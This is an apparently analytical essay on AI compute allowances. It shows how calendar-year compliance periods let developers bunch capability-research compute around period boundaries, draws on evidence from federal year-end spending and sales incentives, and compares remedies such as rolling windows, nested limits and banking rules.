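# Preventing surges at the end of compliance periods under AI compute allowances: rolling windows, multi-year periods and limits on banking

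## Compute allowances and the problem of the period boundary

A compute allowance limits how much compute an AI developer may use in a set period to make its models more capable. Compute is the work done by AI chips, which developers measure in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training a leading model uses a very large number of chips for months, and the experiments leading up to it use even more compute. Regulators can therefore hope to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without forbidding it, by limiting compute.

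*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not yet exist. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, signed it. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the purpose is for capabilities to advance slowly enough that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

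Allowances ration compute, rather than researchers or ideas, because AI research proceeds largely by trial and error. Researchers, human or artificial, propose changes to a model and need chips to test which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats researchers and compute as complements, so a shortage of either limits the usefulness of the other. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research to help from AI. Tadepalli lowers that share to less than half by accounting for the extra compute a company would want once its researchers worked faster. The exact share is uncertain because this correction depends on an assumption about how a sensible company spends.

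Another practical advantage of compute is that an inspector can count it. Calero (2026) argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that caps may be easier to monitor when they apply to a physical quantity, and that companies already have to track their compute carefully. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute between uses.

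An allowance of this kind covers only capability research, so that term has to be defined. The most detailed attempt is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal also published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group. Dean and Larsen include experiments to improve algorithms and data, the generation and filtering of training data, the training of more capable models, and any in-house use of AI for these purposes. They exclude serving customers, monitoring for misuse, and safety research with little effect on capabilities. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition and that there are many edge cases.

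Estimates of how long such limits would delay AI progress are still rough. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks an AI can complete. Dean and Larsen estimate that their own cap would cause a delay of about a year.

No compute allowance appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still offered only an "early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", with speed limits among its principles. Two weeks earlier, the policy writer Anton Leicht had complained that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it, though he thinks governments will attempt it anyway (Leicht, 2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*). Supporters of pacing also disagree about which instrument to use. Lifland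 (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours caps on research compute. Amodei would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety, and would add a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors.

### Why a limit on pace needs a period

Pace is an amount divided by a time, so a rule that limits pace has to fix both. The time is easy to overlook when the limit is a share. "No more than 15% of compute for capability research" could mean 15% of each hour's compute or 15% of a year's. Under the hourly version, a developer can never put more than 15% of its chips on a training run. Under the yearly version, it can put all its chips on a run for several weeks, provided it does little or no capability research for the rest of the year.

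The compliance period is the time over which the regulator totals a developer's use and compares it with the allowance. A short period holds use close to the intended rate at every moment, but it leaves little room for ordinary unevenness, because research comes in bursts, hardware fails, and a large training run needs many chips at once. A longer period accommodates this unevenness but gives the same flexibility to a developer that wants to race. A surge is any stretch in which use runs well above the average rate that the rule is meant to hold. Boundary bunching is the concentration of use just before or just after the date on which one compliance period ends and the next begins.

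The designer must also decide what happens to allowance that a developer leaves unused. Banking means keeping it for a later period, and the accumulated stock is called the bank. Borrowing means using a later period's allowance early. If a rule permits neither, each period's allowance can be used only in that period.

Some limits avoid the period-boundary problem because they cap a level rather than a rate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before the later stages of its training. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it, each company would commit not to cross a given level until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. Developers would have no unused allowance to save under such a rule. But the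 rule would not control how fast they move from one permitted level to the next, which is the purpose of an allowance.

### How the published proposals treat time

The oldest of the proposals is a growth target. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, suggested that the largest training runs should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. That is 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months, when the actual trend was about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Nardo anchored the line at 10^24 FLOP in 2022, so the ceiling on any model in year Y is

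10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP.

The year-by-year table in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* allows 10^25 FLOP in 2027. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and would have been delayed until March 2029 under this target.

The ceiling applies to all the compute that has gone into a model, including the training of any earlier model it builds on, and it depends only on the date. A developer that trains nothing for five years does not get a higher ceiling as a result. The target also allows a developer to train one model right up to the ceiling in one month and another in the next. Nardo's target limits how fast the largest model can grow but not how much compute a developer uses per period, so questions of averaging and banking do not arise. Nardo fixed the start of the line at 1 January 2022 because, if it started from the day of an agreement, anyone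 who wanted a looser limit would gain by stalling the talks.

Calero's proposal, from June 2026, is closer to a true allowance. It would cap the total compute that each company can use for research and development "in a given year", with a progressive tax on use just below the cap. A company could earn a higher cap by winning approval for a safety case, a structured argument that it can manage faster progress. The compliance period is explicitly a year, but Calero does not specify whether that means a calendar year or any twelve consecutive months, and the proposal has no provision for unused compute. If the government assessed the tax on the yearly total, it would have little effect on when companies use compute, since a company would owe the same for steady use as for one burst in December.

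Calero's one defence against concentrated use is a separate cap on the size of individual training runs. This would keep companies from "dumping all their R&D compute into a massive single training run", and would also guard against evasion, because a large run is hard to disguise as something else. But a company could still carry out several runs of the permitted size in quick succession, or crowd a year's experiments into a few weeks.

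Dean and Larsen's proposal is the closest to a working design. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish each category's share of compute for an outside auditor to verify. In their illustrative disclosure, capability research takes 64% of a company's compute before any pacing and customers get 19%. The delay of about a year assumes a 15% cap from January 2027.

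Dean and Larsen suggest that a company might publish a disclosure every two weeks, covering its compute use over those two weeks. Their steps for logging, classifying and disclosing compute do not specify whether a cap would apply to each fortnight or to the whole year, and they include no rule on saving unused allowance. Suppose a developer runs its whole fleet on capability research for a little under four fortnights and does none for the other twenty-two. Its reports would accurately show 100% several times and then zero for most of the year, and its average for the year would be 15%. The developer would flagrantly break the cap if it applied to each fortnight, but would comply if it applied to the year. Frequent reports would at least let outsiders see a surge while it was under way.

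An earlier plan from the same group, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for capability research. It also doesn't specify a period for measuring these shares. It does warn that if the rule went as far as a pause, with all compute going to customers, companies might "frontload data generation for later usage".

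The only averaging period proposed for research compute is therefore a year, and none of these proposals sets a banking rule. The omission is understandable in sketches published quickly, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any given detail. But anyone who turns one of these proposals into law will have to add a banking rule.

### The worked example

We can compare the possible clauses using one imaginary developer whose fleet of chips stays the same size. One fleet-day is the work of all those chips running for one day. The developer is allowed to use 15% of its compute for capability research, so its allowance for a year is 0.15 × 365, or about 55 fleet-days.

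The developer wants to train a frontier model, and the run needs 80 fleet-days. With every chip in use, that takes 80 days. At a steady 15% of the fleet, it takes 80 ÷ 0.15, or about 533 days, nearly a year and a half. Under a 15% cap, a surge can therefore run at no more than about 6.7 times the permitted pace.

The 80 fleet-days is an illustrative figure and, if anything, a large one. Calero puts final training runs at only about a tenth of a company's research compute, based on one estimate for one laboratory in one year. By that ratio, a developer that used 64% of its fleet for research would devote about 23 fleet-days a year to final runs. The developer in the example is therefore devoting far more compute than usual to one model, which leaves little of its allowance for experiments during the run. Running at full speed is also an extreme case, because it leaves no compute for customers.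 A developer that could spare only 64% of its fleet would need 125 days for the run, which is still less than a quarter of the 533 days.

Real fleets grow, and a cap set as a share of compute grows with them. If the law let developers bank unused percentage points, a point saved in one year could allow twice as much computing after the fleet had doubled. Banked chip-hours or FLOP would not grow with the fleet. The two kinds of bank are equivalent when the fleet is held constant.

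### Three kinds of surge

Suppose that the compliance period is the calendar year and that unused allowance lapses on 31 December. A developer that has held its allowance in reserve all year, perhaps in case of later need, reaches the autumn with 55 fleet-days left. It can legally run its whole fleet on capability research from 7 November to the end of the year. Even a developer with no intent to evade the limit has a reason to do this, because the allowance would otherwise lapse. The burst in this example is 25 fleet-days too small for the frontier run.

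Those are available on 1 January, when a new allowance begins. By using two years' allowances back to back, the developer can run at full speed for about 110 days across the boundary, twice as long as one year's allowance permits. If the frontier run starts on 22 November and ends on 9 February, it draws 40 fleet-days from each year and leaves about 15 in each for other research. The run then takes 80 days instead of the 533 that the rule was meant to require, and an auditor who checks either year's total finds nothing wrong.

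A developer that has banked allowance over several years can use it at any time, not only near a period boundary. If unused allowance never lapses, a developer that does no capability research for three years holds 164 fleet-days, enough for two of the example's frontier runs in succession at full speed. A developer in a race might wait for a rival's release or a better algorithm, and then use everything at once.

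Each of these developers stayed within the legal limit over the years in question, because it offset its burst by using less compute at another time. A defender of flexible rules will reply that this is enough. It would be for a gas that builds up slowly in the atmosphere, since the total matters far more than the month of release. But there are grounds for thinking that compute is not interchangeable between dates. Calero makes a similar point about developers, observing that a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it but denying that compute is interchangeable in this way between developers.

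Slowing down is more valuable at some times than at others. Calero argues that preparation achieves most in a "critical window", when AI systems are close to having dangerous capabilities but don't have them yet, and that a slowdown which ends before the window can be useless or slightly harmful because progress rebounds afterwards. AI Futures Project likewise cares most about slowing down late, when the systems are strongest. A developer that saves compute in the early years and uses it in the later ones does the opposite, going at full speed when slowing down matters most. However, a developer that saves compute also forgoes experiments, so its algorithms improve more slowly. How far that offsets the later burst depends on how much the developer can learn from others.

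A surge can also make possible a training run that would not otherwise happen. The research group Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. At a steady 15% of the fleet, nine months yields about 41 fleet-days. A developer held to that rate would probably forgo the 80 fleet-day run and do one half the size. A surge would let it complete the larger run in under three months.

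The main remedies change either the compliance period or the rules for saved allowances. A rolling window is a compliance period of fixed length that ends on the current date and moves forward every day, week or month, so a developer's counted use never resets to zero on a set date. Multi-year periods give developers more flexibility about when to use compute, and a legislator can pair them with interim checks, which are partial tests of compliance before the period ends. Under discounted banking, a saved allowance covers less use than a current one, for example half as much. A bank limit caps how much unused allowance a developer, or all developers together, may hold.

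These remedies can work against one another. If unused allowance expires, developers can't bank it, but any developer with some left in November has a reason to use it. Letting developers keep the remainder removes that reason, but after three years of low use the developer in the example has banked 164 fleet-days.

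## Fixed calendar periods: how large the surge can be and how to detect it

In the worked example, an annual cap of 15% permits a burst at full speed of at most 110 days around New Year. The argument for this maximum applies to fixed periods of any length.

### The worst case

Let A be the allowance for one period, and suppose that any unused allowance lapses when the period ends. A stretch of time no longer than one period can overlap at most two periods, and the developer can use at most A in each, so it can use at most 2A in total. To reach that limit, it does no capability research until late in one period, then uses A just before the boundary and another A just after it.

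If the cap is a share c of the fleet and the period lasts T days, then A = cT fleet-days, and the longest possible run at full speed is

2A = 2cT days.

With c = 0.15 and T = 365, that comes to 109.5 days.

An annual cap controls the pace well over a decade but hardly at all over a few months. A developer can fit two allowances into twelve months, three into two years and eleven into ten years, so its average use can exceed the intended rate by 100%, 50% and 10% respectively. The developer can also repeat the surge at every second boundary by running at full speed from early November to late February, doing no capability research for about 20 months, and then starting again.

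A growing allowance makes the surge larger. If next year's allowance is g times this year's, the developer can use (1 + g)A around the boundary. Suppose the fleet doubles at New Year, so that g = 2. The surge still lasts about 110 days, because the second half runs on twice as many chips, but it delivers 164 fleet-days of the old fleet's work instead of 110. The second year's allowance alone is worth 110 of the old fleet-days, and the frontier run needs only 80, so the developer has little need to combine the two years' allowances. The doubled fleet could finish the run in 40 days.

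Shortening the period shrinks the surge in proportion. The last column of the table shows, for each period, the shortest time in which the developer could finish the frontier run without a breach, assuming it can pause the run or continue it on fewer chips.

| Compliance period | Allowance (fleet-days) | Largest surge (fleet-days) | Shortest time for the 80 fleet-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.1 | 4.2 | 520 days |
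| One month | 4.6 | 9.1 | 494 days |
| Three months | 13.7 | 27.4 | 390 days |
| Six months | 27.4 | 54.8 | 235 days |
| One year | 54.8 | 109.5 | 80 days |

Under six-month periods, for example, the run has to draw on three allowances. The developer uses 27.4 fleet-days over the whole middle period and the remaining 52.6 at full speed just before and just after it. The run takes 182.5 + 52.6, or about 235 days.

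With two-week periods, the run takes within two weeks of the intended 533 days, while an annual period does not slow it. The cap slows the run only when 2cT is below 80, which requires a period shorter than 267 days. If Epoch AI is right that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, the difference between short and annual periods is larger still. The most a developer could put into a nine-month run is about 55 fleet-days under three-month periods and 44 under two-week periods, compared with 41 at a steady rate, so the 80 fleet-day run would probably not happen under either.

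Moving the start of the period does not shorten the surge. A year that begins in July permits the same 110 days of full-speed research, but in summer instead of winter. Giving each developer a different start date would prevent them all from surging together, but each could still surge in turn while its rivals could not easily respond. If a regulator kept the date secret until the year was over, a developer could be sure of complying only by staying within its allowance for every possible start date, which is what a rolling window requires.

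Short periods have drawbacks. If a hardware failure stops research for two weeks, a developer under a two-week period permanently loses that period's allowance. The developer also faces a deadline 26 times a year instead of once, though only 2.1 fleet-days are at stake each time.

### Why a developer would save and then spend

The worst case assumes a developer that plans its surge. Much milder motives produce bunching too, and they come from the rule itself.

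The simplest explanation is expiry, but expiry alone would explain only a rush in the last days, not why a developer would still have much allowance left by then. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied US federal agencies, which mostly have to commit their money by 30 September or return it to the Treasury. The model in their 2013 working paper splits the year into two halves. The agency learns how valuable spending is in each half only when that half arrives, and each extra dollar within a half does less good than the one before. The agency therefore holds some money back in case the second half turns out to matter more, then spends everything left in that half even if nothing urgent has turned up. As a result, expected spending is higher in the second half and the average value of that spending is lower.

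An AI developer is in much the same position. In March it does not know whether a rival will release a stronger model in October or whether its own researchers will find a better training method, so it keeps a reserve. If neither happens, it still has the reserve in December.

A cap set as a share of compute gives the developer another reason to be cautious. It cannot calculate 15% of a year's compute until it knows how many chips it had that year and for how many hours. If a delivery might slip from October to January, it is safest to plan on the smaller total and use the difference in late December, once the total is certain.

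The regulator can make the surge worse by basing next year's allowance on this year's use. Economists call the result the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described the use of current performance to set future targets as almost universal in economic planning. An enterprise that does well is rewarded now but faces a harder target later, so it has a reason to hold back. A developer with a compute allowance, by contrast, has a reason to use compute it doesn't need, because low use now brings a smaller allowance later.

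A simple version of the rule shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose that next year's allowance is a weighted average of this year's allowance and this year's use, with weight k on use:

next allowance = (1 − k) × allowance + k × use.

For each fleet-day a developer leaves unused, its allowance falls by k fleet-days the next year, and it stays at that lower level if the developer uses its full allowance from then on. With k = 0.5, a developer that needs only 40 of its 55 fleet-days in a quiet year would have its allowance permanently cut to about 47. It would do better to use the other 15 in December on jobs it doesn't need.

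The ratchet's practical importance is less certain. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, confirms that companies raise managers' targets after good performance. But it rejects the ratchet hypothesis because managers who had done well regarded their next targets as easier to meet, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Superiors apparently raise targets by less than the full improvement in performance. A regulator could show similar restraint, but developers would have to expect it before they left any allowance unused.

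A preset path avoids the problem because the law fixes each year's allowance in advance. A developer's use this year doesn't affect next year's allowance, so the developer can leave some unused without penalty. The drawback is that the legislator has to guess years ahead how much compute a safe pace will require. If the allowances turn out to be too generous, they stay that way until someone amends the law.

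The leading proposal, elifland and romeo's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), defines the cap as a percentage of a company's compute, so the allowance depends on the size of the fleet and not on how much of the last allowance the company used. A developer can't raise its allowance by wasting compute under such a cap, but it can by owning more chips. Dean and Larsen's example disclosure includes idle compute in the total, and they count new racks that have not started work as idle. A regulator therefore has to apply the percentage to the chip-hours available over the whole period. If it used the size of the fleet on 31 December, a large delivery that week would raise the allowance for the entire year.

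Allowances based on past use also reward developers for increasing their use before the rule takes effect. If the first allowance depended on how much capability research a developer did in the year before the law began, every developer would have a reason to do as much as possible that year.

Some caps would change during the year. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a constant 10% cap, from conditional pacing, which applies only when a risk assessment or a capability threshold triggers it. Under conditional pacing, a developer might be restricted one week and not the next. Each date on which the regulator reviews the condition then works like a period boundary, because a developer that expects a tighter cap on Monday will want to finish its experiments by Sunday.

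### Evidence from budgets and sales targets

No one has observed developers under a compute allowance, so evidence on how people behave near the end of a period has to come from other settings. Federal procurement is the best documented case. The working paper by Liebman and Mahoney covers 14.6 million contracts, worth $2.6 trillion, from fiscal years 2004 to 2009. If agencies had spent evenly, they would have spent 1.9% of the total each week. They spent 8.7% in the last week of the year and 16.5% in the last month. Every major agency showed the surge, and the lowest share in the final week was 3.6%.

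Some of the evidence is hard to explain by ordinary seasonality. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended in the East, he received a call asking whether he could spend anything in the three hours left in his time zone. The contract data fit his account. On the last day of the fiscal year, spending in the Pacific time zone was 75% higher on contracts under $100,000, which need less oversight, with no such effect on larger contracts.

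The rush also appears to lower quality. Liebman and Mahoney examined 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion. Each project's rating combined cost, punctuality and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary of the published article, reports that the odds of a lower score were at least 2.3 times as high for projects begun in the last week. Of the last-week projects, 25.79% fell into the two lowest rating groups, compared with 3.04% of the others. A few very large projects account for much of that gap. When every project is weighted equally, 10.6% of last-week projects scored below the middle of the scale, compared with 5.7% of the rest, according to the working paper. The evidence for a fall in quality is therefore somewhat weaker than the evidence for the surge in volume, which is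 well established.

The Justice Department offers a partial test of whether expiry causes the year-end surge, because since 1992 it has been able to carry unused money over into a fund for IT and related projects. It spent only 3.4% of its IT money in the last week, while other agencies spent 12.1% of theirs. Its other spending had no such privilege, and 9.3% of that came in the last week, compared with 8.5% at other agencies. The department's IT share was therefore 5.9 points below its share for other spending, while at other agencies the IT share was 3.6 points above. The difference between the two gaps, 9.5 points, is the estimated effect of being able to carry money over. Good management across the department cannot explain this effect, since its other spending surged as usual. But this is only one department, and the evidence that its year-end projects were also better is very thin,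 because just one of its 15 projects in the data began in the last week.

Private companies show a related pattern. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal year ends and nonlinear incentive contracts*, found in American data from 1985 to 1992 that manufacturers sold more at the end of their fiscal years, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. Companies' fiscal years end at different times, so he could separate this effect from ordinary seasonal changes in sales. Salespeople and executives often earn a bonus for reaching an annual target, which gives them a reason to bring sales forward.

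Sales incentives can cause a surge at the end of a period by making salespeople work harder or by leading them to shift the timing of orders. *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer 1995) found that many industries had lower prices near the end of the fiscal year, but that price cuts could not explain the whole effect. The results fitted a model in which all salespeople vary their effort and only some can influence when customers buy. Steenburgh (2008) concluded that sales bonuses mainly made people work harder and did little to shift the timing of orders. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin 2014) found clear gaming of dates at a large business software company. Its salespeople offered much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would raise their commission, which cost the company 6% to 8% of revenue.

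The disagreement over effort and timing matters for compute. If an approaching deadline only moves research from one month to another, the yearly total stays the same. But if it prompts research the developer would otherwise have skipped, an expiring allowance increases total capability research, the opposite of what the regulator wants.

### How far the evidence applies to compute

A developer can't use more than one fleet-day in a day, so in the last week of December it can use at most seven, about 13% of its annual allowance, and only if it stops serving customers. A large surge therefore has to last for weeks or months, and an inspector who looked only at the final week would miss most of it. Federal spending commitments can surge faster, because an agency can commit a billion dollars in an afternoon by signing a contract for work that can follow over several years.

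If the developer in the example used its allowance the way the average federal agency spends its budget, it would use 8.7% in the last week, or 4.8 fleet-days, by putting 68% of the fleet on capability research. Over the last month it would use about nine fleet-days. That burst would be visible but far short of the 80 fleet-days needed for the frontier run, so use-it-or-lose-it behaviour of this kind would not defeat the cap. Defeating it would take deliberate saving on both sides of the boundary, and the budget and sales studies don't show how common such saving would be among a handful of companies racing one another.

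Low quality also matters differently under compute allowances. In public budgeting, wasteful spending in September is the harm. A regulator who wants to slow AI would worry much less about a December rush of poorly chosen experiments, which add little to capabilities, than about a carefully planned training run, which need not look hurried.

Compute use, unlike sales, may also stay high after the boundary. When a salesperson persuades a customer to buy in December instead of January, January's sales fall. But a developer that wants a long training run has no reason to slow down in January, because it has just received a new allowance. Its compute use would be high in both months, so an inspector looking for the kind of dip that Oyer found in sales at the start of the year could conclude that nothing was wrong.

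Budget law requires federal agencies to spend money on genuine needs of the year for which Congress provided it, so an agency may not order next year's petrol three days before its budget expires. Liebman and Mahoney found very little year-end surge in fuel, where such an order would plainly break the law, and a large one in construction, office equipment and IT, where agencies can more easily defend the timing. A similar test would be hard to apply to AI, because developers can use chip-hours that would otherwise expire to produce data and partly trained models for later use. For example, a developer could use the last of its allowance in December to generate training data for a model that it plans to train in March, and the data would be useful in both years.

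### Finding a surge in compute logs

To look for bunching, an inspector needs to know when each job used its compute. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record this. Each entry for a research job would give its time window, GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), chip type, owner, code and datasets, and pointers to any further jobs or AI agents it started. The company would then convert the hours of different chips into a common unit.

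Their fortnightly public disclosures would be less precise. A disclosure covering 25 December to 7 January might show that capability research used 60% of the fleet, but readers could not tell how much of that use fell in each year. The logs can show the split if they assign compute to the hours when the chips did the work. If they assigned a whole job to the day it finished, a developer could choose which year the job counted towards by ending it shortly before or after midnight on 31 December.

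Economists have a standard method for measuring bunching, which they developed to study taxpayers who report incomes just below the point at which a higher rate begins. They have since used it in areas such as social insurance and regulation. According to a guide on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the researcher marks out a window around the threshold in which the bunching occurs, fits a smooth curve to the data outside the window, and extends the curve across it to estimate what would have happened without manipulation. The excess is the actual figure minus this estimate.

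For compute, the date replaces income and the period boundary replaces the tax threshold. The frontier run from 22 November to 9 February lasts 80 days. If the remaining 15 or so fleet-days of each year are spread evenly over the other 325 days, capability research uses about 4.5% of the fleet outside the run. At that rate, expected use during the run would be 3.6 fleet-days. Actual use is 80, so the excess is about 76 fleet-days.

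That figure overstates how far the developer departed from the intended pace, because the developer's saving had made its use outside the window unusually low. The steady rate of 15% would have allowed 12 fleet-days in the window, so the excess over that rate was 68. An inspector should report both numbers, since the larger one measures the change in behaviour and the smaller one measures the departure from the cap's intended rate.

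The inspector should also fix the window before looking at the data, because a free choice of dates makes it easy to find a surge somewhere. The window's width can be based on how long a developer would take to use up one annual allowance on each side of the boundary. This would take 55 days per side at full speed, or 86 days if the developer could spare only 64% of its fleet. Surges are unlikely to have sharp edges in any case, because training runs start when the code and data are ready and stop for repairs. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar problem among taxpayers who cannot pick an exact income and have to choose from the few opportunities near the one they want. Their bunching spreads out around the threshold, which makes it harder to measure.

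Anagol and colleagues also ask whether researchers lose information by reducing the pattern to a single number. With compute logs they would, because different kinds of surge can have the same total excess. High use before the boundary followed by a return to normal suggests that the developer was using up an allowance about to lapse, especially if the use came from many small jobs with many owners. One large job that runs through New Year suggests a planned surge.

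A tax office can compare millions of taxpayers, but a compute regulator may have only half a dozen developers, each with one boundary a year. The regulator can partly make up for having so little data by repeating the calculation for windows of the same width centred on other dates. If a developer's use rose just as sharply in May and September, a rise at New Year is weak evidence of bunching. Giving developers different start dates does not limit the surge, but it can make the surge much easier to recognise, for the same reason that different fiscal years helped Oyer. A general cause, such as the release of a new chip, would affect all developers in the same month, while bunching would follow each developer's own boundary.

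A surge in December may still have an innocent explanation, and the inspector has to check the possibilities one at a time. The most obvious is new chips. If the fleet grows by half on 1 December, the hours spent on capability research will jump even if its share of the fleet stays the same. The inspector can rule out most such cases by looking at the share as well as the hours, provided that the inspector counts racks from the day they could have started work. Customers may also need fewer chips over the holidays, which would leave more for research and raise its share in late December, but the same rise should have happened in the years before the cap.

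Federal spending jumps in the first week of the fiscal year as well as the last, and Liebman and Mahoney traced most of the first-week jump to property leases that reset annually and to periodic contracts for services such as nursing and cleaning. They also found that when Congress passed budgets ten weeks late, the last month's share of spending rose by about one percentage point, from a base of about 15%. A regulator that issued allowances late could also cause some bunching. To test whether disorganised offices were simply both late and bad at their jobs, Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same office at different times of the year. An inspector could use the owner field in the logs to compare the same research team in December and in June.

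To estimate the size of a surge, an inspector has to assume something about how much compute the developer would have used without the boundary. The developer could always reply that its research was due to peak in December anyway, and the inspector can't conclusively refute this by fitting a curve to the other months. A weaker assumption, about only how quickly use could plausibly have changed from one week to the next, gives a range for the excess instead of one figure. A surge from 4.5% of the fleet to all of it would stand out under almost any such assumption, while a rise from 15% to 20% might not.

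Errors in the logs also make surges harder to detect. Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the fleet, the error would be 4.8 fleet-days over the 80-day window, a small fraction of the 76 fleet-day excess in the frontier run. Bunching of the federal kind would also be detectable, but less clearly, because the developer would use about five fleet-days more than expected in the last month, when the error could be as much as 1.8.

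The same error matters more for the annual total, because a constant error largely cancels out when the inspector compares one part of the year with another, but not when the inspector adds up the whole year. Six per cent of the fleet for a year is 22 fleet-days, or 40% of the allowance. A developer that wanted to hide a surge would label capability research as safety work or customer service in December and January, and label its jobs accurately for the rest of the year. Auditors with limited time should therefore check the jobs near the boundary most closely.

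Lifland divides the auditor's task into verifying that visible compute follows the claimed allocation and verifying that the company is not using hidden compute. A bunching test helps only with the first task. If a developer rented chips elsewhere for its surge, its own logs could still look smooth. Fixed periods also create an opportunity to cheat that a yearly audit might miss. A developer could change the recorded dates of a few jobs to move use from a year in which it had exceeded its allowance to one in which it had some to spare, and the total over the two years would still be correct.

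Even conclusive proof of a surge would not let the regulator punish it, because the surge is legal under a fixed annual period. Fortnightly disclosures would reveal the run by mid-December, about eight weeks before it ends, but the regulator could stop it only if the law also limited compute use over a period that spans the year boundary.

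## Rolling windows and minimum gaps

A rolling window limits compute use over every stretch of a given length, including stretches that span New Year. The frontier run from 22 November to 9 February complies with both annual limits, but it would breach a rolling one-year limit by mid-January at the latest, more than three weeks before training ends.

### The rule and its bounds

Let u(t) be the fleet-days that a developer uses for capability research on day t, W the length of the window in days and A the allowance. The rule requires that, on every day t,

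u(t) + u(t − 1) + … + u(t − W + 1) ≤ A.

The allowance is still A = cW, so a 15% cap over 365 days gives the same 55 fleet-days as the calendar-year version. But the regulator adds up compute use every day instead of once a year.

If a developer can use at most A in any window of W days, a burst lasting W days or less can't exceed A, whereas fixed periods permit up to 2A across a boundary. Over longer stretches, use across n consecutive windows can't exceed nA. A rolling year therefore limits a developer to one allowance in any twelve months and two in any two years, in each case one fewer than a calendar-year cap permits.

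Under a 365-day window, the developer can still use all of A at once. It could start the frontier run at full speed and exhaust its allowance after about 55 days. It would then have to wait until day 365, after which the use from the first days of the run starts to leave the window. Each day from then on, a full fleet-day leaves the window and the developer can use that amount again. The run needs 25 more days, so it takes about 390 days in total.

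In general, a run of N fleet-days takes at least

nW + (N − nA) days,

where n is the number of whole allowances that fit into N with something left over. The table compares the result with the fixed periods of the previous section.

| Length of window or period | Largest burst, rolling (fleet-days) | Shortest time for the 80 fleet-day run, rolling | Shortest time, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.1 | 532 days | 520 days |
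| One month | 4.6 | 520 days | 494 days |
| Three months | 13.7 | 468 days | 390 days |
| Six months | 27.4 | 390 days | 235 days |
| One year | 54.8 | 390 days | 80 days |

Each full cycle of W days delivers exactly A, as steady use would, so the developer gains time only by doing its last burst early. The gain cannot exceed (1 − c)W days, which is 12 days for a two-week window and 310 days for a one-year window.

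The one-year window is less strict for most runs than the 390 days suggest, because 80 fleet-days is a large run. A run of 23 fleet-days, which is closer to Calero's estimate for final runs, takes 153 days at a steady 15%, but could finish in 23 days under a rolling year. A developer that had saved enough of its allowance could finish any run of up to 55 fleet-days as quickly as it could without a cap. It could also repeat the burst every year, doing capability research at full speed for 55 days and then none for 310 days.

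A rolling window removes most of the reason for a year-end rush. If a developer has room for 10 fleet-days in late December, it still has that room on 1 January. Postponing a project by a month delays both its results and the date on which the allowance it uses becomes free again. The developer therefore always has a mild reason to use its allowance sooner, but there is no date on which a large amount lapses. A rolling window gives room back on the schedule on which the developer used it, whereas a continuously accruing allowance refills at a steady rate.

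False dates are also less useful under a rolling rule, because they can't move a job into a different year. A job dated three days too early leaves the window three days too early.

### Nested windows

A two-week window holds the run to almost the intended pace but, like a fixed two-week period, leaves no room to catch up after a hardware failure. A one-year window leaves that room but controls the pace much less tightly. The designer can apply both limits at once, with a higher rate allowed over the shorter window.

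Suppose that capability research may use at most 30% of the fleet's compute in any 14 days (4.2 fleet-days) and at most 15% in any 365 days (54.75 fleet-days). If a failure stops the work for a fortnight, the developer can catch up fully in the next fortnight. If the developer surges, it can run at twice the intended pace for half a year, but it will then have used its whole annual allowance and must wait for the other half. The remaining 25 fleet-days take another 84 days at the 30% rate, so the frontier run takes about 449 days instead of 390.

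The benefit is clearer for the smaller run of 23 fleet-days, which would take 72 days under the nested limits, compared with 23 days under the one-year window alone.

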